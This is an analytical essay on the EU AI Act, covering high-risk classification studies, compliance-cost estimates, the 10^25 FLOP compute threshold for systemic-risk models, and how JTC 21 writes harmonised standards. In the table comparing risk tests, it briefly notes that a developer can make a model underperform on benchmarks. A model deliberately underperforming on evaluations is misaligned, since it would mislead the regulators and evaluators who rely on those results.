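The two camps conflict when they have to share resources. Suppose the AI Office can hire ten more people. They could test whether a new model helps with cyberattacks, or work on guidance and supervision for systems that judge people. Supporters of stricter model oversight argue that a model failure could be very large and hard to reverse. Those who favor stronger rights protection want to address present harms, because AI systems already affect job applicants, benefit claimants and migrants, who often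 cannot tell that anything went wrong.

The division of work reduces this conflict. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, which do not apply until December 2027. For the next year, the Office can therefore concentrate its technical evaluators on models with little harm to the people whom AI systems assess. Moving the staff who write the high-risk guidelines would be a mistake, because providers are designing their systems now. At the national level, a government that spends its money on a team of model experts may have less for the authority that investigates hiring tools.

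The camps also disagree about what counts as a systemic risk. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the Commission's technology chief while the Code was a draft, quoted the Act's recital on systemic risks, which mentions harmful bias, discrimination and threats to democratic values. The final Code left discrimination out of the risks every signatory must assess.

Rights groups have a strong argument, because one biased model can affect thousands of hiring tools built on it. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also be biased. If every signatory had to test for discrimination, the Code would cover more of the harm people already experience, but the companies and the AI Office would have less time for the dangers that only the most capable models pose. A separate bias test for all widely used models would fit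 the problem better, though the Act does not currently require one.

The two camps tend to want different kinds of openness. Rights groups ask for public registers because journalists and affected people can use them. Many proposals for stricter model oversight rely on officials with confidential access, since published details could help attackers. Groups that already object to the secrecy around police AI may see a government team inside an AI company as more state power without public scrutiny. Publishing the team's general findings and withholding only the dangerous details would partly address that concern.

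## Whether the high-risk category covers the right systems at a bearable cost

Companies complain that the high-risk category includes too many harmless systems and that compliance costs too much. Rights groups object that it leaves out harmful systems, because their use is not on the list or because their providers claim an exemption. Both complaints could be true. The duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody has yet measured what compliance costs or whether it prevents harm. Existing studies classify systems on paper or estimate costs from assumptions.

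A count of high-risk systems also shows little about whether they are the harmful ones. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the Act's risk levels to an "abstract risk assessment", in which lawmakers judged whole categories of use in advance. The count therefore shows only how many systems fit those categories.

### How many systems are high-risk

In 2021 the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes AI use in companies, tested this estimate in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) by applying the Act's draft texts to 106 business systems from a public library. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, found 40% unclear, and thought one system might be prohibited. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while 13 of the 14 marketing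 and sales systems were low-risk.

The high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. That range mostly reflects vague drafting, and the Commission has since tried to answer some of the questions behind it. For example, appliedAI could not tell whether a company that looks for money laundering because the law requires it is acting for the police. Under the draft guidelines of May 2026, a system used for this purpose is not on the high-risk list. The 2023 results also don't account for the exemptions in Article 6(3), according to the notes to appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*.

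*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (appliedAI Institute, 2026), the largest study since the Act became law, covers 628 German AI start-ups and 2,451 uses of their products. It classified each use by a vote among five language models, and two human reviewers checked the result. Of the 559 start-ups it could classify, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German AI start-ups and asked the Commission to revisit its cost assumptions.

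The institute counted companies while the Commission counted applications, which weakens the comparison. A start-up with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counts as high-risk. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of the 2,451 uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher because some start-ups will have several high-risk uses, but the published figures do not include it.

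The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions, which makes its estimate of the high-risk share too high, and relied on descriptions from company websites, which could bias the estimate in either direction. It finished before the Commission published its draft guidelines, whose broad reading of "intended purpose" could make more general-purpose systems high-risk. The institute expected the 2026 amendment to change only the dates, but the final text also narrowed the definition of a safety component.

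### Whether people and language models agree

Providers classify their own systems, so the category works only if different people reach the same answer. People seem to agree on the central cases. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems. All five classified a CV-ranking tool as high-risk. The other system outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics. Three experts considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers had chosen it because its classification was contestable, so the split shows that hard cases exist but not how common they are.

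In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training judged a related question, whether AI systems comply, by rating extracts from technical documentation. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Of the three who rated one credit-scoring system's risk management, two gave it a 5 and one gave it a 1. If lawyers differ this much over compliance, national authorities could too.

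People in industry can struggle with product law when they classify AI systems. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large company classified AI systems using an online questionnaire. In the main round, 21 of 67 participants had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about whether EU product law covers the system and requires an outside assessment. The study measured difficulty, not accuracy, so some participants who reported no difficulty may have answered incorrectly.

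Many small firms will use free online tools instead of a lawyer. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. In 48 reports from eight questionnaire tools, 65% of sentences on average contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is right when facts are missing, but the reports often did not identify which fact would resolve the doubt.

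Language models do better on clear descriptions. In the appliedAI Institute's study, the majority vote of five models matched the final human label for 89.6% of start-ups, though the reviewers saw the models' answer first, which probably raised the agreement. The models flagged every start-up that the reviewers called high-risk, but also 49 that the reviewers considered low-risk. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which uses generated scenarios, the classifier found 88% of the high-risk systems, and 82% of the systems it labelled high-risk were high-risk. The five models in the first study are now well behind the best ones. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they cannot supply a fact that the provider left out of the description.

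### What the 2021 cost study counted

Most cost figures in circulation go back to the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone carried it out for the Commission before the Act was proposed. They imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated the cost of meeting five requirements from an earlier policy paper.

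The total came to €29,277 per system per year, or 17% of the development cost. Accuracy and security testing was the largest item, at €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764. Subtracting the work that companies already do lowers the total to €18,629. This reduction is an estimate based on how much data each industry uses, not on observations of what companies did.

The study priced staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at its workshop considered too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would add about €11,000 to the study's estimate of €29,277. The study also assumed an outside certification costing €16,800 to €23,000, which the final Act does not require for most listed uses. But its five requirements did not include the public register or several other duties that lawmakers added later.

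The largest cost is the quality management system. The study put setting one up at €80,000 to €160,000, and upgrading an existing one at €5,280. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) gave a higher total of €193,000 to €330,000 for a new system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it.

### One tool, four bills

Suppose the software firm that sells the tool for ranking job applicants has either 10 employees and one high-risk system, or 100 employees and ten such systems. The table applies the 2021 study's figures to both cases. Each system costs €18,629 for the yearly work and €4,800 for the technical file. Setting up a quality system costs the firm €80,000 to €160,000, while upgrading an existing one costs €5,280. The firm also trains each employee for 30 or 20 minutes. It pays no certification fee, because makers of such tools assess their own compliance.

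| First-year cost per high-risk system | No quality system yet | Quality system in place |
|---|---|---|
| 10 employees, one system | €104,000–184,000 | €29,000 |
| 100 employees, ten systems | €32,000–40,000 | €24,000 |

Once a firm has a quality system, its size has little effect on the cost per system. A small firm without one pays at least three times as much per system as a larger firm without one, because it cannot spread the set-up cost across as many systems. The study modelled a firm with 100 employees, so €80,000 may be too high an estimate for a firm of ten, particularly as the Act lets small firms scale down their procedures. Using CEPS's higher total, however, would roughly double the estimate for the small firm.

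The dispute over cost therefore depends largely on how many providers already have a quality system. Commission staff said most do and that including the cost of one would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). This is plausible for makers of medical devices, but less so for young software companies. Experts consulted for the 2021 study said many software-only firms were having to certify a quality system for the first time under the medical device rules.

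Compliance can be a serious expense for a start-up. appliedAI Institute cites the 2021 study's estimate that a company with 50 employees and one product would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. The median start-up in the institute's sample had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, depending on the risk class, so compliance could use up roughly a tenth to a fifth of that money. The institute did not find that high-risk start-ups had raised less, but its funding data date from July 2024, before the Act entered into force.

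### Figures that lost their assumptions

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the 2021 study to predict that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. CEPS replied that this estimate treated every AI system as high-risk and ignored the work companies already do. The study put the cost at €347 million to €726 million if 10% of systems were high-risk. Even at 25%, the total would be about €0.9 billion to €1.8 billion.

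The Center also put the cost for a small business with one high-risk product at up to €400,000. CEPS suspected that the Center had added the highest set-up cost for a quality system, €330,000, to a year's maintenance at €71,400. Only a firm starting from nothing would pay this much, and the maintenance would also cover its later products. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeat both the €400,000 and the 17%.

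*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a newer Commission cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for products already subject to safety and quality rules. The article does not name a document for this range, which matches neither the compliance nor the certification estimates in the 2021 study. The range should not be used as an official estimate unless its source is found.

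The argument for the 2026 amendment is that late standards raise compliance costs. It does not show what the duties will cost once the standards exist, and neither do company surveys. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), 47% of 15 respondents spent less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and data protection law, whereas the 2021 study assumed about 29 hours a month for a single system. The reported hours may be lower only because most of these organisations were still in early preparation. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), companies could not yet determine the full cost, but many expected to need more than 12 months after the standards were final. If they were right, they will not be ready by December 2027 if the standards arrive that year.

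### Three cases of harm

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues planned to test a third system, which scored people for welfare fraud, but dropped it because journalists rather than the provider had written its documentation. Outsiders often learn how such systems work only after a scandal. Three well-known cases from before the Act show what Annex III would probably have covered.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for checks. The model treated nationality as a risk factor, which the country's data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people can receive essential benefits or must pay them back. Because the model profiled applicants, no exemption would have applied, even if the tax authority had argued that choosing files for staff to examine was only a preparatory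 task.

**SyRI**, a Dutch government system, combined data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life. Annex III would probably cover its use for benefits, and the profiling rule would again block the exemptions. However, the government had not disclosed the risk model, and SyRI would not have been an AI system under the Act if officials had written all the model's rules by hand.

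Austria's public employment service planned to allocate support to jobseekers according to their predicted chance of finding work. Its statistical model gave women a lower score. The data protection authority ordered a stop in 2020, and litigation followed. Annex III would apply if this support counts as an essential public service, which seems likely. The employment service could still have argued that a simple formula fitted to past data is not AI. As Schnitzer and colleagues note, the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some systems with a "limited capacity" to analyse patterns, but do not define that term.

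In all three cases the list and the exemptions work fairly well, but the definition of an AI system is weaker. An agency could avoid the high-risk duties by using a model simple enough to fall outside that definition, even though the person it wrongly flags suffers the same harm.

These cases are an easy test, because all three were publicly known before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. Private uses missing from the list, such as software that selects tenants, are a harder test. Coverage would not have prevented all the harm in the three cases. Dutch officials reclaimed whole years of benefits over small errors, and better documentation of the model would not have changed that policy.

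### What data from 2027 and 2028 could show

Four kinds of evidence would test these claims:

- **Registrations.** From December 2027, the EU database should show how many providers register a high-risk system for a listed use and how many claim an exemption. It will miss high-risk systems in regulated products, older systems that do not have to comply, and providers that wrongly believe they are outside the list.
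- **Random checks.** If national authorities examined a random sample of exempt and unregistered systems, they could estimate how often providers misclassify them. Checks prompted by complaints would mostly find the worst cases.
- **Company accounts.** Actual spending per system, separated by firm size and by whether the firm already had a quality system, could replace the 2021 assumptions. For AI in regulated products, these figures cannot exist before the duties start in August 2028.
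- **Harm inside and outside the category.** Serious incident reports will cover only high-risk systems. To find harmful systems that the list misses, researchers would also need complaints to equality bodies, data protection authorities and courts.

Because older systems are exempt, researchers could also compare hiring tools launched shortly before 2 December 2027 with similar tools launched shortly after it, and check whether the later ones treat applicants more fairly and what they cost to bring to market. Firms with the weakest tools have the most reason to launch early, so the researchers would have to compare tools that performed similarly before the deadline.

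## Whether training compute is a good test of systemic risk

The Act sorts AI systems by their use, but general-purpose models mainly by whether their training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That number only measures how much arithmetic went into training the model, so the test works only if models trained with more of it are also more dangerous.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A company cannot test whether a model helps with cyberattacks until it has trained the model, but it can estimate the training compute beforehand. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that outsiders can check compute without seeing a company's trade secrets. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP also costs about $7 million, by one estimate they cite, so the duties fall on companies with large budgets.

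Training compute has also correlated with capability. In a comparison of 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next piece of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, treats compute as a sign of a model's risks as well as its capabilities.

According to Erben and colleagues, training compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. This seriously limits its use as a test of systemic risk, which often comes from a particular skill, such as finding unknown software flaws.

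### How to estimate it

A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. With the same number of tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below it. But the smaller model would also cross the threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens, and some developers already use 36 trillion.

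The formula is simple but fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

A company can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. Meta used 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of top speed, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days. The 100,000 chips that xAI had in one cluster by July 2024 would need about three days.

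The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method and allow an error of 30%. A company could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that is really above the threshold. The guidelines also set out which compute counts:

| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and the company's later training of the same model | Yes |
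| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples the company discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

If a company generates 100 answers and trains its model on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It must also count compute used after the first training run, so a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train crosses the threshold if the company later uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to improve it. The Commission expects providers to track the total throughout a model's life, but the recital it relies on mentions only improvements "prior to deployment". A provider could therefore dispute whether training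 after release counts.

Erben and colleagues recommended counting less compute. They would have left out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, because it is hard to trace who generated the data and how much compute that took. For a merged model, they would have counted only the compute used to train the largest of the models combined.

### How many models are above the threshold

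Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 22 more that are probably below that threshold but might exceed it. The newest date from about mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. The list covers models worldwide and includes one that was still in training, so it is not a count of the models subject to duties under the Act.

Most of the estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer published too little information, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10²⁵.

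The 33 models come from 12 developers, and the lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected 5 to 15 companies to need the chapter. So far, the threshold has covered more models but few developers beyond the large ones.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the research organisation GovAI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to be much help to an office deciding how many evaluators to hire.

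### Where compute and capability come apart

Critics point to several ways in which a model can become more capable without much more training compute.

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The small model's maker does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned from high-quality synthetic data. Its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. They note that small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones across fields, so a good mathematics score does not show that a small model is dangerous.

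It is harder to tell whether more recent commercial models are above the threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below it because they are small, but OpenAI has not shared enough about their training to show how much they learned from larger models.

The gap may be smaller when a company distils its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation when it explains why it defines "model" broadly. It could therefore argue that the distilled version is part of the same model as the larger one. A competitor that trains on the larger model's outputs would start a separate compute count.

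Reasoning models use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, so they can perform better without more training. The improvement is large enough that Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of o1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches duties to this extra computation at the time of use.

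Erben and colleagues reply that firms further down the supply chain apply these techniques, so a threshold for model developers need not cover them. This argument is unconvincing when a company sells its own reasoning model and sets how long the model runs before answering. They argue more convincingly that such computation should count if it happens during training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it, so a count that ignored the games would have missed almost all of the compute used.

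Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but Epoch AI's method estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ based on its high scores. Part of that gap could be error in the method. DeepSeek's later R1 model used about 20% of its compute for training after the main run, which improved its reasoning disproportionately. None of the 33 models listed by Epoch AI is from DeepSeek. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP today can therefore be more capable than one that exceeded that threshold when lawmakers chose it.

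A model that can run code and browse the web can do more than the same model in a chat window, but its training compute is identical. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that rules for agents should also take into account how autonomously they operate and how much compute they use while running. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission accepts that autonomy or tool use can be "decisive" when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, though it calls its views on agents preliminary. The argument about tools rests mainly on what they make possible, so there is less measured evidence for it than for the argument about efficiency.

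The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects in principle to thresholds based on a single measure because they depart from technological neutrality, the idea that law should not favour one technical approach over another. In practice, companies might choose a training method because it keeps them below the threshold, even if another method would be better or safer.

### Compute as a first filter

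*Training Compute Thresholds* defends compute as an imperfect proxy for risk but the most suitable "initial filter" for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The Act allows mistakes in either direction to be corrected, since providers above the threshold can contest their classification and the Commission can designate models below it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of the criteria for designation concerns compute.

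The remedy for models the threshold wrongly includes works better than the remedy for models it misses. A provider whose model is above the threshold knows the model well and has a strong incentive to correct a mistake. If the model is below the threshold, the provider has no duty to notify, so the Commission first has to find it. Even then, the provider's systemic-risk duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision to designate the model. By that time the model may have been on sale for months, or people may have already downloaded its weights.

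The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold is harder to use on specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The paper is right that the compute figure does not prevent this. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its rough test for those covers models that generate language, images or video. It would have to treat ESM3 as an exception to that test. If it refused, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models would not apply to ESM3, however dangerous the model was.

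### What the Joint Research Centre and the panel could add

Fifteen outside experts worked on classification for the Joint Research Centre between September 2024 and June 2025. The European Commission (2025) published six of their studies, which do not represent its official position. One covers compute, and the others cover which models count as general-purpose, when a modified model becomes a new one, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and a model's reach.

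The table compares compute with the main alternatives. The first three rows draw on Erben and colleagues.

| Test | Can a company estimate it before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Misses capability that comes from better methods, tools or longer reasoning |
| Training cost | Yes | No agreement on which costs to include, and compute gets cheaper every year |
| Benchmark scores | Not reliably | Most tests are narrow, and a developer can make a model underperform |
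| Reach, such as the number of users | Not reliably | A popular model may be harmless, and a dangerous one may have few users |

Benchmarks come closest to measuring the capabilities that the law is concerned with. Combining many of them into one score would make the result harder to manipulate, but a high general score would not show that a model can help someone make a weapon. Since benchmarks can only be run on a finished model, they would work better as a second check than as a replacement for the compute threshold.

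The Scientific Panel could help design that check by choosing a small set of tests for models just below the threshold. The AI Office could then use comparable results to designate models, instead of waiting for someone to notice a problem. Erben and colleagues suggest that experts follow the evidence on the threshold continuously, with formal reviews twice a year.

### What would justify changing the threshold

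As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a delegated act to change the threshold. The 2026 amendment did not change it, and in September *Beyond Training* still listed it as in force.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that the AI Office could concentrate on roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, that would have been too high in mid-2025, when only two of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10²⁶. Several models without an estimate, such as o3, might also have been above it. The case for raising the threshold has probably become stronger since then, because the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year.

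However, the number of models alone does not justify the change. Test results showing that models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP rarely have dangerous capabilities would be better evidence. If the Office merely lacks the staff to examine every model, it can start with the most capable without lifting the others' duties.

Lowering the threshold would make sense if dangerous models kept appearing below it and the Commission could not designate them quickly enough. A single such model would justify designating that model, but not lowering the threshold. A lower threshold would also cover many older and weaker models, which is why Erben and colleagues consider it a last resort.

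Replacing training compute as the test of systemic risk would require evidence that it no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The AI Office could look for this evidence by running the same tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control on models ranging from those trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to the largest available. It should test each model with the tools and reasoning time that real users have. If many models below the threshold performed as well as those above it, the Commission would have good reason to rely on test results instead and keep compute only as an early warning that a large model is coming.

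## Who writes the technical standards and codes

Lawmakers set a number for the compute threshold, but not for most of the Act's duties. For example, a firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Parliament and the Council left others to work out what that means in practice. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, are mainly responsible for doing this for AI systems. For general-purpose models, 13 outside experts led the writing of the Code of Practice.

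### From a request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In February 2026 the European Commission described the committee's procedure to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. So far one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed that procedure.

1. **Request.** The Commission asks for standards and sets a deadline. It first did so for high-risk AI in May 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the Act, and it revised the request in June 2025.
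2. **Drafting.** Experts whom the national standards bodies appoint write the text in working groups. Commission officials attend and comment, but they do not vote or draft.
3. **Public enquiry.** The national bodies put the finished draft out for comment. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 dates from October 2025.
4. **Formal vote.** The national bodies vote on the revised text. Individual experts have no vote. For EN 18286 this stage ended on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
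5. **Assessment and citation.** The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

EN 18286 came out in July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), though the European Parliament's briefing dates its publication to October. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Parliament or a member state can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

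A firm that follows EN 18286 can now presume that it meets the duty to have a quality management system. But the firm can have a good procedure for choosing an accuracy target and still not know which target a regulator would accept.

### Why the other standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed the April and August 2025 deadlines, and in October 2026 all the other requested standards were still in development.

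The draft standards had basic problems shortly before the first deadline. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them and criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Several more months were unlikely to be enough to fix these problems by consensus.

The committee could not simply adopt existing international work either. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has been available since 2023, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation. A firm that followed it could record a biased tool for ranking applicants as a threat to its reputation, whereas the Act requires the firm to consider how the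 tool affects the applicants.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Technical Board above JTC 21 took two decisions in autumn 2025 to support the committee. Under measures that CEN and CENELEC announced that October, a standard can be published after a successful enquiry without a formal vote, and small groups of experts were to finish the most delayed drafts. The measures should save months, but when the vote is skipped, national bodies lose their last chance to reject a text that changed after the enquiry. EN 18286 still had its formal vote.

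EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. At the same pace, a standard on accuracy would have to reach the enquiry by December 2026 to be cited before the rules for listed uses begin. Skipping the formal vote would allow the enquiry to start somewhat later.

The 2026 amendment gave the standards bodies more work. Article 40 now requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. A maker of medical devices would benefit from one combined standard, but the bodies that have to write it are already late with the separate ones.

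### The fallback of common specifications

If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can write common specifications itself under Article 41. It adopts them as an implementing act, which a committee of member states votes on. Following them gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A company that uses its own solution instead must justify that it is at least equivalent.

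The Commission may adopt common specifications only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that does not match the request or does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. There must also be no standard for the requirement in the Official Journal, and none expected within a reasonable period. The missed deadlines satisfy the first condition. Whether the second is met depends on how long a "reasonable period" is, and the longer the delay lasts, the more easily the Commission can argue that this period has passed.

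In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning to use this power. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, and it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to write but does not give a presumption of conformity.

The Commission's caution is reasonable for most listed uses, where providers assess their own systems whether or not a standard exists. It is harder to defend for biometrics, where providers need a notified body until standards or specifications exist. A short set of specifications for biometric systems would therefore be the most useful first step.

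### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, 16% were academics, and 9% (about 13 people) came from civil society. When the group put these figures to the Commission, officials said in January 2025 that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. They acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

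A year later, however, the Commission pointed the Ombudsman to a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be right. The Observatory grouped consultancies with companies, while a self-employed consultant could have ticked "independent" in the questionnaire. Whether such a person belongs with industry depends on who pays for the work, but the committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who else took part, or who those people work for, when they use information that is not in the official minutes. The questionnaire results are on the same closed platform, so the public can see only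 the Commission's summary of them and the Observatory's count.

Even an exact count of participants would be weak evidence of influence, since one expert who drafts the text has more influence than ten who only follow the emails. Comparing successive drafts with the comments each participant submitted would be a better test, but outside researchers cannot easily do this because CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies.

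Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment standards. The trade union confederation chairs the inclusiveness group. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. These roles are evidence against the idea that a few large technology companies run the whole committee. They are weaker evidence that people affected by AI are well represented, because small software firms also have an interest in lighter duties.

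The Commission helps weaker groups take part by giving a total of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. This funds their work on all European standards, not only those on AI. Even so, the Commission's own evaluation found that they struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of expertise. The organisations also thought that fragmented participation at national level reduced their impact. A small rights group may not have the staff for even one national committee, which puts it at a disadvantage to a multinational that can send employees to committees in several countries.

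The Observatory also asked why JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission replied that the national standards body organising a meeting chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next one, in Bath. Meeting in a company's office is poor judgement for a committee accused of being too close to industry, but it does not show that Microsoft changed any text.

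### Whether a technical committee can settle a question of rights

Suppose the ranker shortlists 20% of the men who apply and 16% of the women. A statistician can say how to measure that gap and how many applicants it takes to rule out chance, but whether the gap is acceptable is not a statistical question. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring under which they generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ranker would be exactly at that threshold. EU equality law has no such general figure.

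If JTC 21 writes a numerical limit into a standard, a private committee will have decided how much unequal treatment a hiring tool may produce. But if it leaves the limit to each provider, a firm could choose a lenient one and still claim the presumption of conformity.

The checklist that the Commission uses to assess standards has criteria both for and against setting a figure. A standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and verify compliance objectively, which favours a figure. But a standard should also avoid interpreting legal requirements, and it is hard to set an acceptable gap without doing so. The checklist was made for ordinary products. Its criterion that requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources suits a lift door much better than a quality management system.

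The Commission accepted in January 2025 that building fundamental rights into product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". It pointed out that more rights specialists take part in this work than in work on other safety standards, including experts from Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in the committee, five from the AI Office's regulation unit. The Commission has chosen to assess the finished standards with its own staff and the Joint Research Centre instead of outside consultants.

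These safeguards are real, but the Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that was properly developed and matches the law. It can only cite the standard, cite it with restrictions or refuse it. With the deadline close, it would be difficult for the Commission to refuse a bias standard because of one lenient threshold.

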